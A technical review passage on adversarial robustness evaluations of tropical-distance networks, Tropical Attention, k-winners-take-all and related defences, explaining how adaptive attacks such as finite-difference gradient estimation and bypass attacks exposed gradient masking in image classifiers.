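The experiments used two base networks. LeNet5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s with smooth tanh activations in all but its last layer. ModifiedLeNet5 follows the 2024 design, with ReLUs and max pooling, and adds a layer of ten ReLUs. Grindstaff and colleagues trained each base once with a linear output layer and once with a tropical one. All four networks classified more than 99% of the test digits correctly. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the mean ℓ2 size of the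 perturbations in brackets.

| Base network | Output layer | Attack | One start | Ten random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModifiedLeNet5 | Linear | Plain CW | 97% (1.63) | 100% (1.25) |
| ModifiedLeNet5 | Tropical | Plain CW | 42% (1.82) | 59% (2.05) |
| ModifiedLeNet5 | Tropical | Modified CW | 63% (1.99) | 87% (1.59) |
| LeNet5 | Linear | Plain CW | 97% (2.08) | 100% (0.94) |
| LeNet5 | Tropical | Plain CW | 61% (2.51) | 73% (1.06) |
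| LeNet5 | Tropical | Modified CW | 72% (2.28) | 98% (1.26) |

Together, the two changes raised the success rate on tropical networks from 42% to 87% on ModifiedLeNet5 and from 61% to 98% on LeNet5. They changed only the attacker's search, not the networks or their decision boundaries, so the extra successes are adversarial examples that plain CW had missed. This is direct evidence of gradient masking.

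The two changes together added more than the sum of their separate gains. On ModifiedLeNet5, the modified distance added 21 points, the random starts added 17, and both together added 45. On LeNet5, the figures were 11, 12 and 37. A plausible explanation is that a random start puts the search somewhere with a usable slope and the modified distance then keeps it from oscillating, but Grindstaff and colleagues did not test this.

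Even plain CW with a single start did much better than in 2024, with 42% success on ModifiedLeNet5 compared with an error of 5.97% on the original tropical network. The two networks differ in training and in the number of features that reach the tropical layer, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of the 2024 result could be due to ordinary choices, such as the range of values for c, and not only to the lack of an attack adapted to tropical geometry.

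The attack also worked better on LeNet5 than on ModifiedLeNet5 in every tropical comparison. LeNet5's tanh activations may be responsible, because they always pass some gradient backwards, whereas a ReLU passes none when its input is negative.

The paper does not state how many digits were attacked, so small differences are hard to interpret. If there were 100, chance alone could shift a success rate of 87% by about 7 points in either direction. Chance could then explain the gap between 98% and 100%, but the jump from 42% to 87% would be far too large.

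### Why a stronger attack may be possible

The modified attack still failed on 13% of the digits for the tropical ModifiedLeNet5. CW does not limit the size of the perturbation, so the attack failed on these digits because its search did not find an adversarial example.

The results for the linear networks also show that the basic search was weak. On LeNet5 with a linear output, which has no defence, ten starts cut the mean perturbation from 2.08 to 0.94, so perturbations from a single start were on average more than twice as large as necessary. Carlini and Wagner's implementation, with 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, succeeded on all 1,000 of their MNIST test cases when it used the margin. The 2025 version with one start failed on 3% of cases for both linear networks.

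The formula for the modified distance could also be improved, because it can rank two classes in the wrong order. Suppose an image's features differ from centre A by (3, 0, 0, 0) and from centre B by (2, 2, 2, 0). The tropical distances are 3 and 2, so the network classifies the image as B. With a threshold of 1, the modified distances are 2 and 3, which makes A appear closer. If the true class is A, the attack has already succeeded but keeps pushing for misclassification, which can make the perturbation larger than necessary. If the true class is B, the attack stops pushing too early, as if the image had already crossed the boundary.

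Another weakness is that adding the same constant to every feature can change the modified distance but not the tropical distance. If every feature exceeds the centre's corresponding coordinate by between 10 and 13, no difference is below −τ, so the second sum is empty and the attack does not use the features that determine the minimum. An attacker could avoid this by first shifting each list of differences so that its maximum and minimum are equally far from zero, which leaves the tropical distance unchanged.

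The modified distance does not remove every flat zone. At (−5, 5, 0), with centres (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) and a threshold of 3, the modified distances are 4 and 4.5. The same two features determine both distances, so the gradients cancel. Complete cancellation is less likely with more features, because the two sums would have to include the same features with the same signs. The 13% of failures could come from such zones, from oscillation or from too few starts, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish these causes.

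### What remains of the defence

Even under the strongest attack on each network, fooling the tropical networks took larger perturbations on average. On ModifiedLeNet5, the mean perturbation was 1.59 for the tropical output and 1.25 for the linear output, an increase of 27%. On LeNet5, the means were 1.26 and 0.94, an increase of 34%.

Part of this gap could be real robustness, because the tropical layer changes how the whole network trains and may put the decision boundary somewhat further from the images. If the mean covers only successful attacks, as is usual, it leaves out the digits on which the search failed. Those digits may be the furthest from the boundary, in which case the true gap would be larger.

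Unfinished optimisation could produce the same gap. The perturbation sizes are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, and they were still falling quickly as starts were added. On the tropical LeNet5, going from one start to ten cut the modified attack's mean perturbation from 2.28 to 1.26 and raised its success rate from 72% to 98%. Nothing indicates that the mean had levelled off by ten starts. A test with 100 or 1,000 starts would show whether the gap between the tropical and linear networks continues to shrink.

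The success rate and the mean have to be read together, because a stronger attack can raise the mean by succeeding on harder images. On the tropical LeNet5 with ten starts, the modified attack succeeded on 98% of the digits and plain CW on 73%, but the modified attack's mean was higher, at 1.26 compared with 1.06. If the modified attack also averaged 1.06 on the digits that plain CW had broken, it averaged about 1.84 on the additional 25%.

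The remaining gap is modest, even if it is real. With linear outputs, the mean was 0.94 for LeNet5 and 1.25 for ModifiedLeNet5. Switching from LeNet5 to ModifiedLeNet5 made about as much difference as adding the tropical layer, and the tropical LeNet5 had about the same mean as the linear ModifiedLeNet5.

None of these figures gives the robust accuracy at a fixed budget ε, which depends on the share of images that have an adversarial example no larger than ε. The mean perturbation size doesn't determine this share. If every perturbation had a size of 1.26, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 would never succeed. If half had a size of 0.5 and half 2.02, the mean would still be 1.26, but the attacker would succeed half the time. A 98% success rate without a budget therefore doesn't mean a robust accuracy of 2% at any particular ε.

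The mean perturbation size does give a rough bound on the error if the budget is large. The 2024 experiments allowed an ℓ2 budget of 2.8 on MNIST. On the tropical LeNet5, at most 45% of the successful perturbations can be larger than 2.8, because otherwise their mean would exceed 1.26. At least 55% are therefore within the budget, and since the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the error is at least about 54%. The same calculation gives at least 38% for the tropical ModifiedLeNet5. Both are higher than the 27.59% error that ℓ2 PGD produced on the 2024 tropical network, which had a similar base. This is another reason to doubt the PGD figure, though it doesn't prove that the 2024 network was equally fragile.

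There is no such bound for ℓ∞ budgets. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.26 changes each pixel by 0.045 if it is spread evenly over the image, which is within the MNIST budget of 0.1, but by 0.89 if it is concentrated equally in two pixels. The 2025 paper reports neither the largest pixel changes nor any attack with an ℓ∞ budget, and it covers only MNIST. The tropical network's lower ℓ∞ errors in 2024, which were the better part of the evidence for the defence, therefore still come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the tropical layer. A natural next test would be PGD with the modified distance, several random starts and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

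The public record shows one version of *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, dated 28 March 2025. Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no revised or journal version and no independent evaluation of the tropical network. The published evidence for the defence and the published attack on it therefore both come from groups that include Yoshida.

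## Tropical attention and its robustness tests

Pasque, Teska and Yoshida, who helped design the 2024 network, later worked with Baran Hashemi on a network that uses tropical distance in its inner layers instead of its last one. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) changes the attention mechanism of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer receives a list of tokens, each represented by a vector of features, and attention combines information from different tokens. Here the tokens are mostly numbers rather than words, and the network has to solve puzzles such as finding shortest routes. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, claims stability under adversarial attacks, and the final version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

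### From dot products to tropical distances

In ordinary attention, each token has a query, a key, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To update a token, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key to score how strongly the tokens interact. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Tropical attention replaces each of these operations.

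1. An ordinary linear layer and a ReLU process the features. The network then takes the logarithm of each feature and subtracts a learned constant. A feature that the ReLU set to zero becomes −∞.
2. Max-plus matrices produce the queries, keys and values. Each entry is the largest sum of a feature and a learned weight.
3. The score of a pair of tokens is minus the tropical distance between the query of one and the key of the other.
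4. The network adds each token's score to every entry of its value. Each output feature is the largest of these sums over all tokens.
5. An exponential undoes the logarithm, and another ordinary linear layer follows.

Suppose there are three tokens with two features each, and the query of the first token is (3, 0).

| Token | Key | Query minus key | Score | Value | Score plus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
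| 1 | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 | (4, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (−2, −2) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (3, −4) | −7 | (6, 5) | (−1, −2) |

The second token matches the query perfectly because its key differs from the query by the same amount in both entries. In the last column, the largest first entry is 3, from token 1, and the largest second entry is 1, from token 2. The output is therefore (3, 1), or about (20.1, 2.7) after the exponential. A softmax of the same scores would give the tokens weights of 27%, 73% and 0.07%, and the weighted average of the values would be about (2.5, 1.0).

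### Why it suits algorithms

The shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the shortest distance to the neighbour plus the length of the road from there. Negating the distances turns this into a maximum of sums, the same form as step 4. Many dynamic programming algorithms build their solutions by repeating such steps.

Hashemi and colleagues prove that tropical attention can exactly reproduce T rounds of such a calculation on N towns, using T layers with N heads each (heads are attention calculations that run in parallel). The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The models in the experiments had one layer and two heads, far fewer than this construction needs for most of the tasks. Hashemi and colleagues argue in their conference slides that a shallow network can be enough.

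They also argue that softmax spreads its weight too thinly over long lists. If one item's score is 3 higher than every other item's, softmax gives it 74% of the weight in a list of 8 items but only 2% in a list of 1,024, while a maximum selects it in both.

Hashemi and colleagues trained models on inputs of length 8 and tested them on inputs of length 64, or 16 for graph problems. The tropical model did best on all eleven tasks, sometimes by a very small margin. On Quickselect, which finds the k-th smallest number in a list, its F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at best 100%) was 68%, compared with 3% for ordinary softmax and 17% for a variant that adapts its sharpness. On inputs with larger values than in training, it did best on eight of the eleven tasks. Both results support the argument that max-plus arithmetic suits these algorithms, but neither test involved an attacker.

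### Which part is 1-Lipschitz

The theoretical case for robustness is that the mechanism is "1-Lipschitz", meaning its output never changes by more than its input does. Hashemi and colleagues rely on a known theorem that multiplication by a fixed max-plus matrix is 1-Lipschitz in tropical distance. If every entry of a vector rises by at least a and at most b, then every sum of an entry and a fixed weight also rises by between a and b, and so does the largest of those sums, so the spread of the changes can't exceed b − a.

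The theorem applies to the projections in step 2, where each vector contains all the features of one token. It also applies to step 4 if the scores stay fixed, but there each vector contains one feature across all tokens, so a bound for one step doesn't simply carry over to the next.

The scores also change with the input. If no feature changes by more than t after the logarithm, then each entry of a query, key or value changes by at most t, each difference between a query and a key by at most 2t, and the tropical distance by at most 4t. With the change in the value added, the output before the exponential changes by at most 5t. This argument therefore bounds the mechanism's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant between the logarithm and the exponential by 5 instead of 1.

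If we instead measure each token's change in tropical distance, the formulas of the first version allow no finite constant. In the example, adding 20 to both features of the third token after the logarithm is a change of size zero in tropical distance, and it leaves all the scores for the first token's query the same. But the third token's value becomes (26, 25), and the output moves from (3, 1) to (19, 18), a tropical distance of 1. An unsigned summary of the published *Tropical Attention* describes a variant that subtracts each token's own largest feature. This would rule out the example, but the query and the key can still each move by 1 and change the distance between them by 2.

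A weakness of taking maxima is that a single token with a large enough value determines the whole output of tropical attention. With softmax in the same example, adding 20 to the third token's value while keeping the scores fixed would move the average by only about 0.013, because that token has so little weight.

The logarithm makes tropical attention very sensitive to changes in small features. Suppose the projections leave the features unchanged, and a query and a key both equal (0.01, 1) before the logarithm. The tropical distance between them is 0, so after the exponential that token contributes its full value. If the key's first feature falls by 0.009, to 0.001, the distance rises to 2.3 and the contribution shrinks to a tenth. An even smaller change can have the same effect when the feature is closer to zero, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds from the features before the logarithm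 to those after the exponential.

The abstract of the published *Tropical Attention* states the 1-Lipschitz property in "tropical projective space", where vectors that differ by the same constant in every coordinate count as the same point. This does not cover the logarithm, the exponential or the ordinary layers around them. A robustness certificate for the trained network would need bounds on all of these, which the theorem does not provide.

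Tropical distance still has one advantage over the dot product. Changing one entry of a query by 1 changes the tropical distance to a key by at most 1, but changes the dot product by the size of the key's corresponding entry, which can be arbitrarily large. This is a reasonable argument for tropical scores, but it doesn't establish how complete networks compare.

### The "adversarial" test

Hashemi and colleagues define adversarial generalisation in the usual way, as low error under the worst perturbation within an ℓp budget, but their experiment tested random perturbations. They perturbed each input with probability 0.5, using a random integer from a range chosen for the task. The attack did not search for harmful changes, and it used neither gradients nor the network's outputs.

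The table gives results for this test only. Percentages are F1 scores, where higher is better, and the other figures are mean squared errors, where lower is better. The two baselines had the same depth, width and number of heads as the tropical model.

| Task | Values in training | Random integer | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive softmax | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced partition | 1 to 10 | 10 to 30 | 13.28 | 2.83 | 0.28 |
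| Bin packing | 1 to 10 | 10 to 30 | 0.24 | 10.20 | 0.12 |
| Shortest paths | 1 to 15 | 1 to 10 | 48.87 | 39.86 | 29.44 |
| Fractional knapsack | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 9.12 | 8.56 | 5.58 |
| Knapsack | 1 to 10 | 10 to 30 | 92 | 55 | 27 |
| Fewest coins for an amount | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Convex hull | 0 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Quickselect | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 18% | 22% | 50% |
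| Connected components | links | links switched | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Subset sum | −5 to 5 | 10 to 30 | 2% | 3% | 85% |
| Three numbers with a given sum | −20 to 20 | 40 to 60 | 60% | 62% | 66% |

The tropical model had the best score on ten of the eleven tasks. Gradient masking can't explain this result, because the perturbations were random. But resistance to random changes is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, as the maxout networks trained on noisy digits showed. The gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes should be smaller for lists of eight numbers than for images with hundreds of pixels, but it is still a factor of about 2.8 for a plain weighted sum of eight numbers with equal-sized weights.

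The perturbations were also large. In the subset-sum task, which asks whether some of the numbers add up to a target, the training numbers went up to 5, while the random integers ranged from 10 to 30. Such changes often alter the correct answer, but the paper describes the labels for seven of the eleven tasks, including this one, as computed from the clean data.

This scoring can penalise correct answers. The knapsack task asks for the greatest total value of items that fit within a weight limit. If an item in the best selection becomes worth 20 more, the correct answer also rises by 20. A network that reported the new answer would get a squared error of 400, while one that still gave the old answer would get zero. Low error here means that the output stayed near the old answer, not that the network solved the changed problem.

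The most striking result, 85% on subset sum against 2% and 3%, may have a trivial explanation. If the eight numbers and the target are drawn evenly from the training ranges, the answer is "yes" for roughly five lists in six. A network that always answered "yes" would then score between about 83% and 91%, depending on the version of F1, so the 85% doesn't show that the tropical model learned anything more, though it may have.

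In the connected components task, where a model must identify which points of a graph are linked, the perturbation switched connections on or off. If it switched each possible connection with probability 0.5, the new graph would carry no information about the original, so no model could recover the original answer from it. That would explain why all three models scored badly.

It is also hard to tell how much damage the perturbations did, because the results tables in the first version list no scores on unaltered inputs and no variation between training runs. The tropical model's 50% on Quickselect could mean that it resisted the perturbations better than the baselines, or that it was better at the task to begin with.

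The first version of the *Tropical Attention* abstract referred to adversarial attacks, but the published version claims "high robustness against perturbative noise", which describes a random test more accurately. But the slides by Hashemi and colleagues list adversarial attacks as an example of the perturbations that tropical geometry naturally resists.

### How to test it properly

An attacker would have to adapt PGD to the max operations, because PGD could stall on tropical attention as CW did on the tropical last layer. In the three-token example, a small change to the third token does not affect the output, so the gradient with respect to that token is zero, but a large change can make that token alone determine the output.

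Robustness on these tasks can be tested without gradients, because the inputs are short lists of whole numbers. If an attacker may change one number in a list of eight by up to 5 in either direction, there are only 80 altered lists to try. Changing two numbers adds another 2,800. For each list, an exact algorithm can compute the new correct answer, and the tester can compare it with the network's. If the network got every altered list right, that would certify its robustness to these changes on the original list, because the test would have covered all of them.

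The slides also mention tests on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for transformers that includes classifying CIFAR-10 images. Using an adapted version of PGD on that task, with the usual ℓ∞ budgets, would allow a direct comparison with other image classifiers.

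## k-winners-take-all and other defences broken by adaptive attacks

The tropical networks have not yet had a full adaptive evaluation, but several related defences have, and their failures suggest where a tropical network might be weak. The clearest case is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed as a replacement for ReLU. They wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", which amounts to deliberate gradient masking.

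### How k-winners-take-all works

A ReLU treats each neuron separately and keeps its value if it is positive. k-WTA compares all the neurons in a layer, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio γ instead of k. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 neurons keeps its 100 largest values. In a convolutional layer, k-WTA compares values across all channels and positions.

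Suppose a layer has five neurons and k = 2, and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs with weights (1, 1, 1, −1, 1). The table shows what happens when the third value falls by 0.02.

| | Values in the layer | After k-WTA | Next neuron with k-WTA | Next neuron with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 1.2, 2.01, 2, 0.5) | (3, 0, 2.01, 0, 0) | 5.01 | 4.71 |
| After | (3, 1.2, 1.99, 2, 0.5) | (3, 0, 0, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 4.69 |

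The fourth neuron replaces the third. Both have the value 2 when they swap, so the neuron they feed into jumps by 2 times the difference between their weights, or 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4. A smaller γ tends to make the jumps larger because neurons then swap at a higher value.

A k-WTA network is affine as long as the winners in every layer stay the same. It is therefore piecewise linear, but it is discontinuous at the borders between pieces. Tropical rational functions are always continuous, so the theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover k-WTA networks, even though they select winners by comparing values.

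### Why the jumps should stop an attacker

A gradient describes only the piece that contains the current point. In the example, the gradient predicts that lowering the third value by 0.02 will lower the next neuron by 0.02, but the actual drop is 4.01. If most steps of an attack cross a border between pieces, the gradient is a poor predictor of their effect.

Xiao and colleagues support this with a theorem about a single layer with random weights and no biases. Let the layer have m inputs and l neurons. With high probability, the set of winners changes for every input whose distance from x, measured at right angles to x, is at least √β times the length of x, provided that l is at least of order

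(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ).

The distance is measured at right angles because multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the winners unchanged. The theorem implies that wider layers have finer pieces, but it requires enormous widths. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm about 6% of the image's. With γ = 0.1 and an unspecified constant set to 1, the condition requires more than 100 million neurons, while the widest layers of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 have about 65,000.

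The pieces were small in practice anyway. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin of a trained k-WTA network along a random direction and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. But neither the theorem nor the plot concerns the distance to the decision boundary.

Xiao and colleagues also considered backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a known way around missing gradients. The attacker runs the real network to get its output, but computes gradients with a smooth approximation in place of the component that lacks them. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

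The same jumps do not prevent training, although training also follows gradients. Xiao and colleagues explain that training adds up the loss over many images, and a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps hardly affect the total. An attacker works on one image, so the jumps are not averaged out unless the attack does its own averaging.

### The reported robustness

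The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with γ = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure under five attacks, including PGD and CW. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with an explicit trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

| Training | Activation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
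| Normal | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6% | 55.0% |

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a normally trained k-WTA network had 62.2% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for a ReLU network. Like the tropical layer, k-WTA seemed to offer robustness with almost no extra computation.

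Xiao and colleagues' only black-box test was a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. The normally trained k-WTA network classified 62.6% of the images correctly when the examples came from a different architecture, and 71.2% when they came from an independently trained copy of itself. Gradient attacks lowered accuracy further, so Xiao and colleagues saw no sign that black-box attacks were stronger. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls the transfer test weak and points out that it left out attackers who can query the network.

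### Measuring the slope over a neighbourhood

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They concluded that the attacker needed a slope that holds over a wider area.

Suppose, for example, that the margin along one direction is made of linear pieces 0.01 wide. It rises with a slope of 1 on each piece and drops by 0.04 at each edge. The gradient is +1 wherever it exists, so an attacker who uses it to lower the margin moves in the wrong direction. But the margin falls by a net 0.03 per piece, an average slope of −3. The margin changes by −0.6 between two points 0.2 apart, so an attacker can recover the average slope by comparing them.

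With many pixels, the attacker can do the same with random perturbations δ, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The estimated gradient of the loss L is the average of

[ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] · δ / (2σ²).

Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps, with 20,000 perturbations per step and σ = 8/255. The conference version of their paper describes these finite differences, but the full version gives a formula that averages the gradients at the perturbed points. Finite differences fit the explanation better, because averaging the gradients on the staircase would still give +1.

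On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the robust accuracy of the normally trained k-WTA network from 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained one from 50.0% (50.7% in the original paper's table) to 0.16%. An adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6% in the original tests, so k-WTA removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides, probably because the PGD attack used during training could not find strong adversarial examples to train on.

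The normally trained network therefore kept 71.2% accuracy in a transfer test, although its true robust accuracy was zero. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A successful transfer attack from a ReLU network to a tropical one would be informative, but a failed attack would be little evidence that the defence works.

The attack is also relevant to the SPSA results for the tropical network. SPSA uses finite differences too, but Pasque and colleagues ran it with 128 samples per estimate and changed each pixel by 0.01. If the loss were exactly linear, an estimate from 128 pairs of probes on a CIFAR-10 image would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the true gradient, compared with 0.87 for 10,000 pairs. Using 128 samples was enough to fool the ordinary networks, but a loss surface with flat zones may need wider probes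 and many more of them.

### Scoring by distance to fixed class centres

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes a defence whose output works much like a tropical layer. Each class has a centre in feature space, fixed before training, and the network picks the class whose centre is nearest in Euclidean distance. The training loss is proportional to the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, which pulls each class into a tight cluster.

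The defence uses the negative distances as logits and applies a softmax. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough to saturate the cross-entropy. Dividing all the logits by a large constant reduces this saturation without changing the predicted class. This change lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%.

Their final attack dropped the softmax. For each wrong class t, with centre μₜ, it used gradient descent to minimise

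‖g(x′) − μₜ‖²,

where g(x′) stands for the features of the altered image. It tried every wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy fell below 0.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The tight clusters had not stopped an attacker from moving an image's features from one cluster to another.

This attack can also be used against the tropical layer, although neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 paper on that layer reports trying it. The attacker would choose a wrong class and reduce the tropical distance to its centre, ignoring the distance to the correct class's centre. CW stalls where the slopes of the two distances cancel, which can't happen when the attack uses only one. In feature space, a single distance has a nonzero slope everywhere except at the centre and at points where features tie.

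For example, suppose the features are (−5, 5, 0), the correct centre is (0, 0, 0) and the wrong centre is (1, 0.5, 0). CW stalls here, but descent on the distance to the wrong centre raises the first feature and lowers the second. The predicted class changes once the first feature passes 0.5. In a full network, this attack would avoid one known cause of failure, but it could still run into inactive ReLUs or oscillate where features tie.

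The successful attack on fixed centres shows that classifying by the nearest centre is not enough to make a network robust. Saturation is probably a smaller problem for the tropical network, so the attack doesn't mean that this network would collapse too.

### ME-Net and the low-rank argument

Pasque and colleagues cite ME-Net as one precedent. This defence drops random pixels from an image and fills the gaps by low-rank estimation. Its classifier trains on many such reconstructions of each image and receives a single random one at test time. *ME-Net* (2019) claims consistent improvements over the best robustness results of the time, under both black-box and white-box attacks.

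The original evaluation was fairly thorough. It used BPDA, approximating the dropping and reconstruction of pixels with the identity function, and added two adaptive attacks. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and applied it to the original. The other restricted the gradient to low-rank patterns. Both were less effective than plain PGD with BPDA, so Tramèr and colleagues judged them poorly suited to the defence.

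The evaluation did not properly account for randomness. Each gradient depended on one random choice of dropped pixels, but the final image had to fool the network under a different choice. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this mismatch by averaging gradients over random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This more than halved the robust accuracy of the normally trained version and lowered that of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%.

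They also found that, with the main estimation method, the low-rank step produced CIFAR-10 images nearly identical to the ones with dropped pixels, so it hardly filled the gaps. The classifier's gradients resembled those of adversarially trained networks, which fits the slight robustness it showed when attacked alone. That robustness is probably real, but training on images with missing pixels may explain it as well as low rank does.

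### When a standard test suite is misled

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of work, so many researchers use a standard suite instead. The best known is AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using a cross-entropy loss and the other a rescaled margin loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square, is a random search that needs only the network's output scores.

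AutoAttack would avoid the badly chosen step sizes and saturated loss that probably weakened PGD in the 2024 tests of the tropical network. But when it was tested on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can be enough, because for any attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it.

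Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such a defence by freezing the weights of an ordinary trained classifier and putting a small convolutional network in front of it. They trained this front end on adversarial examples, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changes the image and contains no component known to spoil gradients.

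They also built ensembles of three such models, which choose a member at random for each query. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 models on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The front end leaves the image almost unchanged, so the bypass attack takes its gradients from the frozen classifier alone.

| Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
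| Single, no front end | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | not run |
| Single, with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Ensemble, no front end | 92% | 2% | not run | 76% | not run |
| Ensemble, with front end | 91% | 89% | 70% (including Square) | 74% | 3% |

The front end makes gradient attacks fail, but Square still breaks a single model. Random switching defeats Square because the scores change between queries for reasons unrelated to the image, but ordinary PGD still breaks an ensemble without front ends. Only an ensemble that combines random switching with front ends withstands both kinds of attack. Such an ensemble of vision transformers kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 1% under the bypass attack. The best model that Boytsov and colleagues cite from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had 71.1% accuracy, although RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.

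When the ensemble started from an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% on adversarial examples made on the classifier without its front end. AutoAttack therefore overstated the ensemble's robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

AutoAttack failed against randomness combined with masked gradients, but not against randomness alone. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures without front ends, and for these AutoAttack gave accuracies slightly below the average robust accuracy of the members, as it should.

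A tropical network is deterministic, so AutoAttack's Square attack could be a useful test of it. A high error under AutoAttack would show that the defence fails. A low error would be better evidence of robustness than the 2024 tests provide, but AutoAttack's attacks are not adapted to tropical distance.

### What the failures imply for an untested defence

Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already faced adaptive attacks, whereas the 2024 evaluation of the tropical network included none. This is a good reason to distrust the tropical network's robustness figures. However, the researchers chose the thirteen from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and none used tropical distance. Their failure rate therefore can't be used as the probability that a tropical network will fail.

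A successful attack refutes a defence's measured robustness, but not necessarily the idea behind the defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may still improve robustness in another form. One defence, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the scores. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 57% under the original adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced it to 43.9%. The underlying adversarially trained classifier alone had 42.5%, so most of the reported robustness was real but came from the training. A fair test of the tropical layer likewise has to compare it with a linear layer on the same base network, with equally strong attacks on both.

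k-WTA is an imperfect guide because the argument for it rested entirely on hiding the gradient. Once the attacker had a usable slope, nothing else protected the network. The tropical layer does limit how fast the margin can change as the features move, and it may lead training to a different base network. Some robustness could survive a good attack, as it did for ME-Net.

It is still hard to know when an attack is good enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that used an adversarially trained detector for each class, and reduced robust accuracy to 37% in one version and 11% in another. One reason they gave for stopping there was that raising PGD to 200 steps and 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. In the 2025 attack on the tropical layer, accuracy did not level off in this way.

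## Linear regions used to certify and to attack ReLU networks

Most attacks on k-WTA and the tropical layer follow an estimated gradient, and they can fail when the gradient is misleading. Inside one linear region the network is affine, so an attacker can instead use simple formulas to compute the distances to the decision boundary and to the edge of the region. Defenders have used these formulas to prove that no adversarial example exists within some radius, and attackers have used the regions to find adversarial examples that PGD and CW missed.

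### Two distances inside one region

Take an input x whose predicted class is c. Throughout its region, the score of each class s is an affine function vₛ · x + aₛ. The weighted sum that enters each hidden ReLU j is also affine, uⱼ · x + bⱼ. The distance from x to the decision boundary, as it appears from inside the region, is

d_D = the smallest value, over all rival classes s, of (score of c − score of s) / ‖v_c − vₛ‖*.

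The region ends where some ReLU switches on or off, so the distance to its edge has the same form:

d_B = the smallest value, over all ReLUs j, of |uⱼ · x + bⱼ| / ‖uⱼ‖*.

The star marks the dual norm, which gives the most a weighted sum can change per unit of perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this norm is the sum of the absolute weights, for ℓ2 it is the length of the weight vector, and for ℓ1 it is the largest absolute weight.

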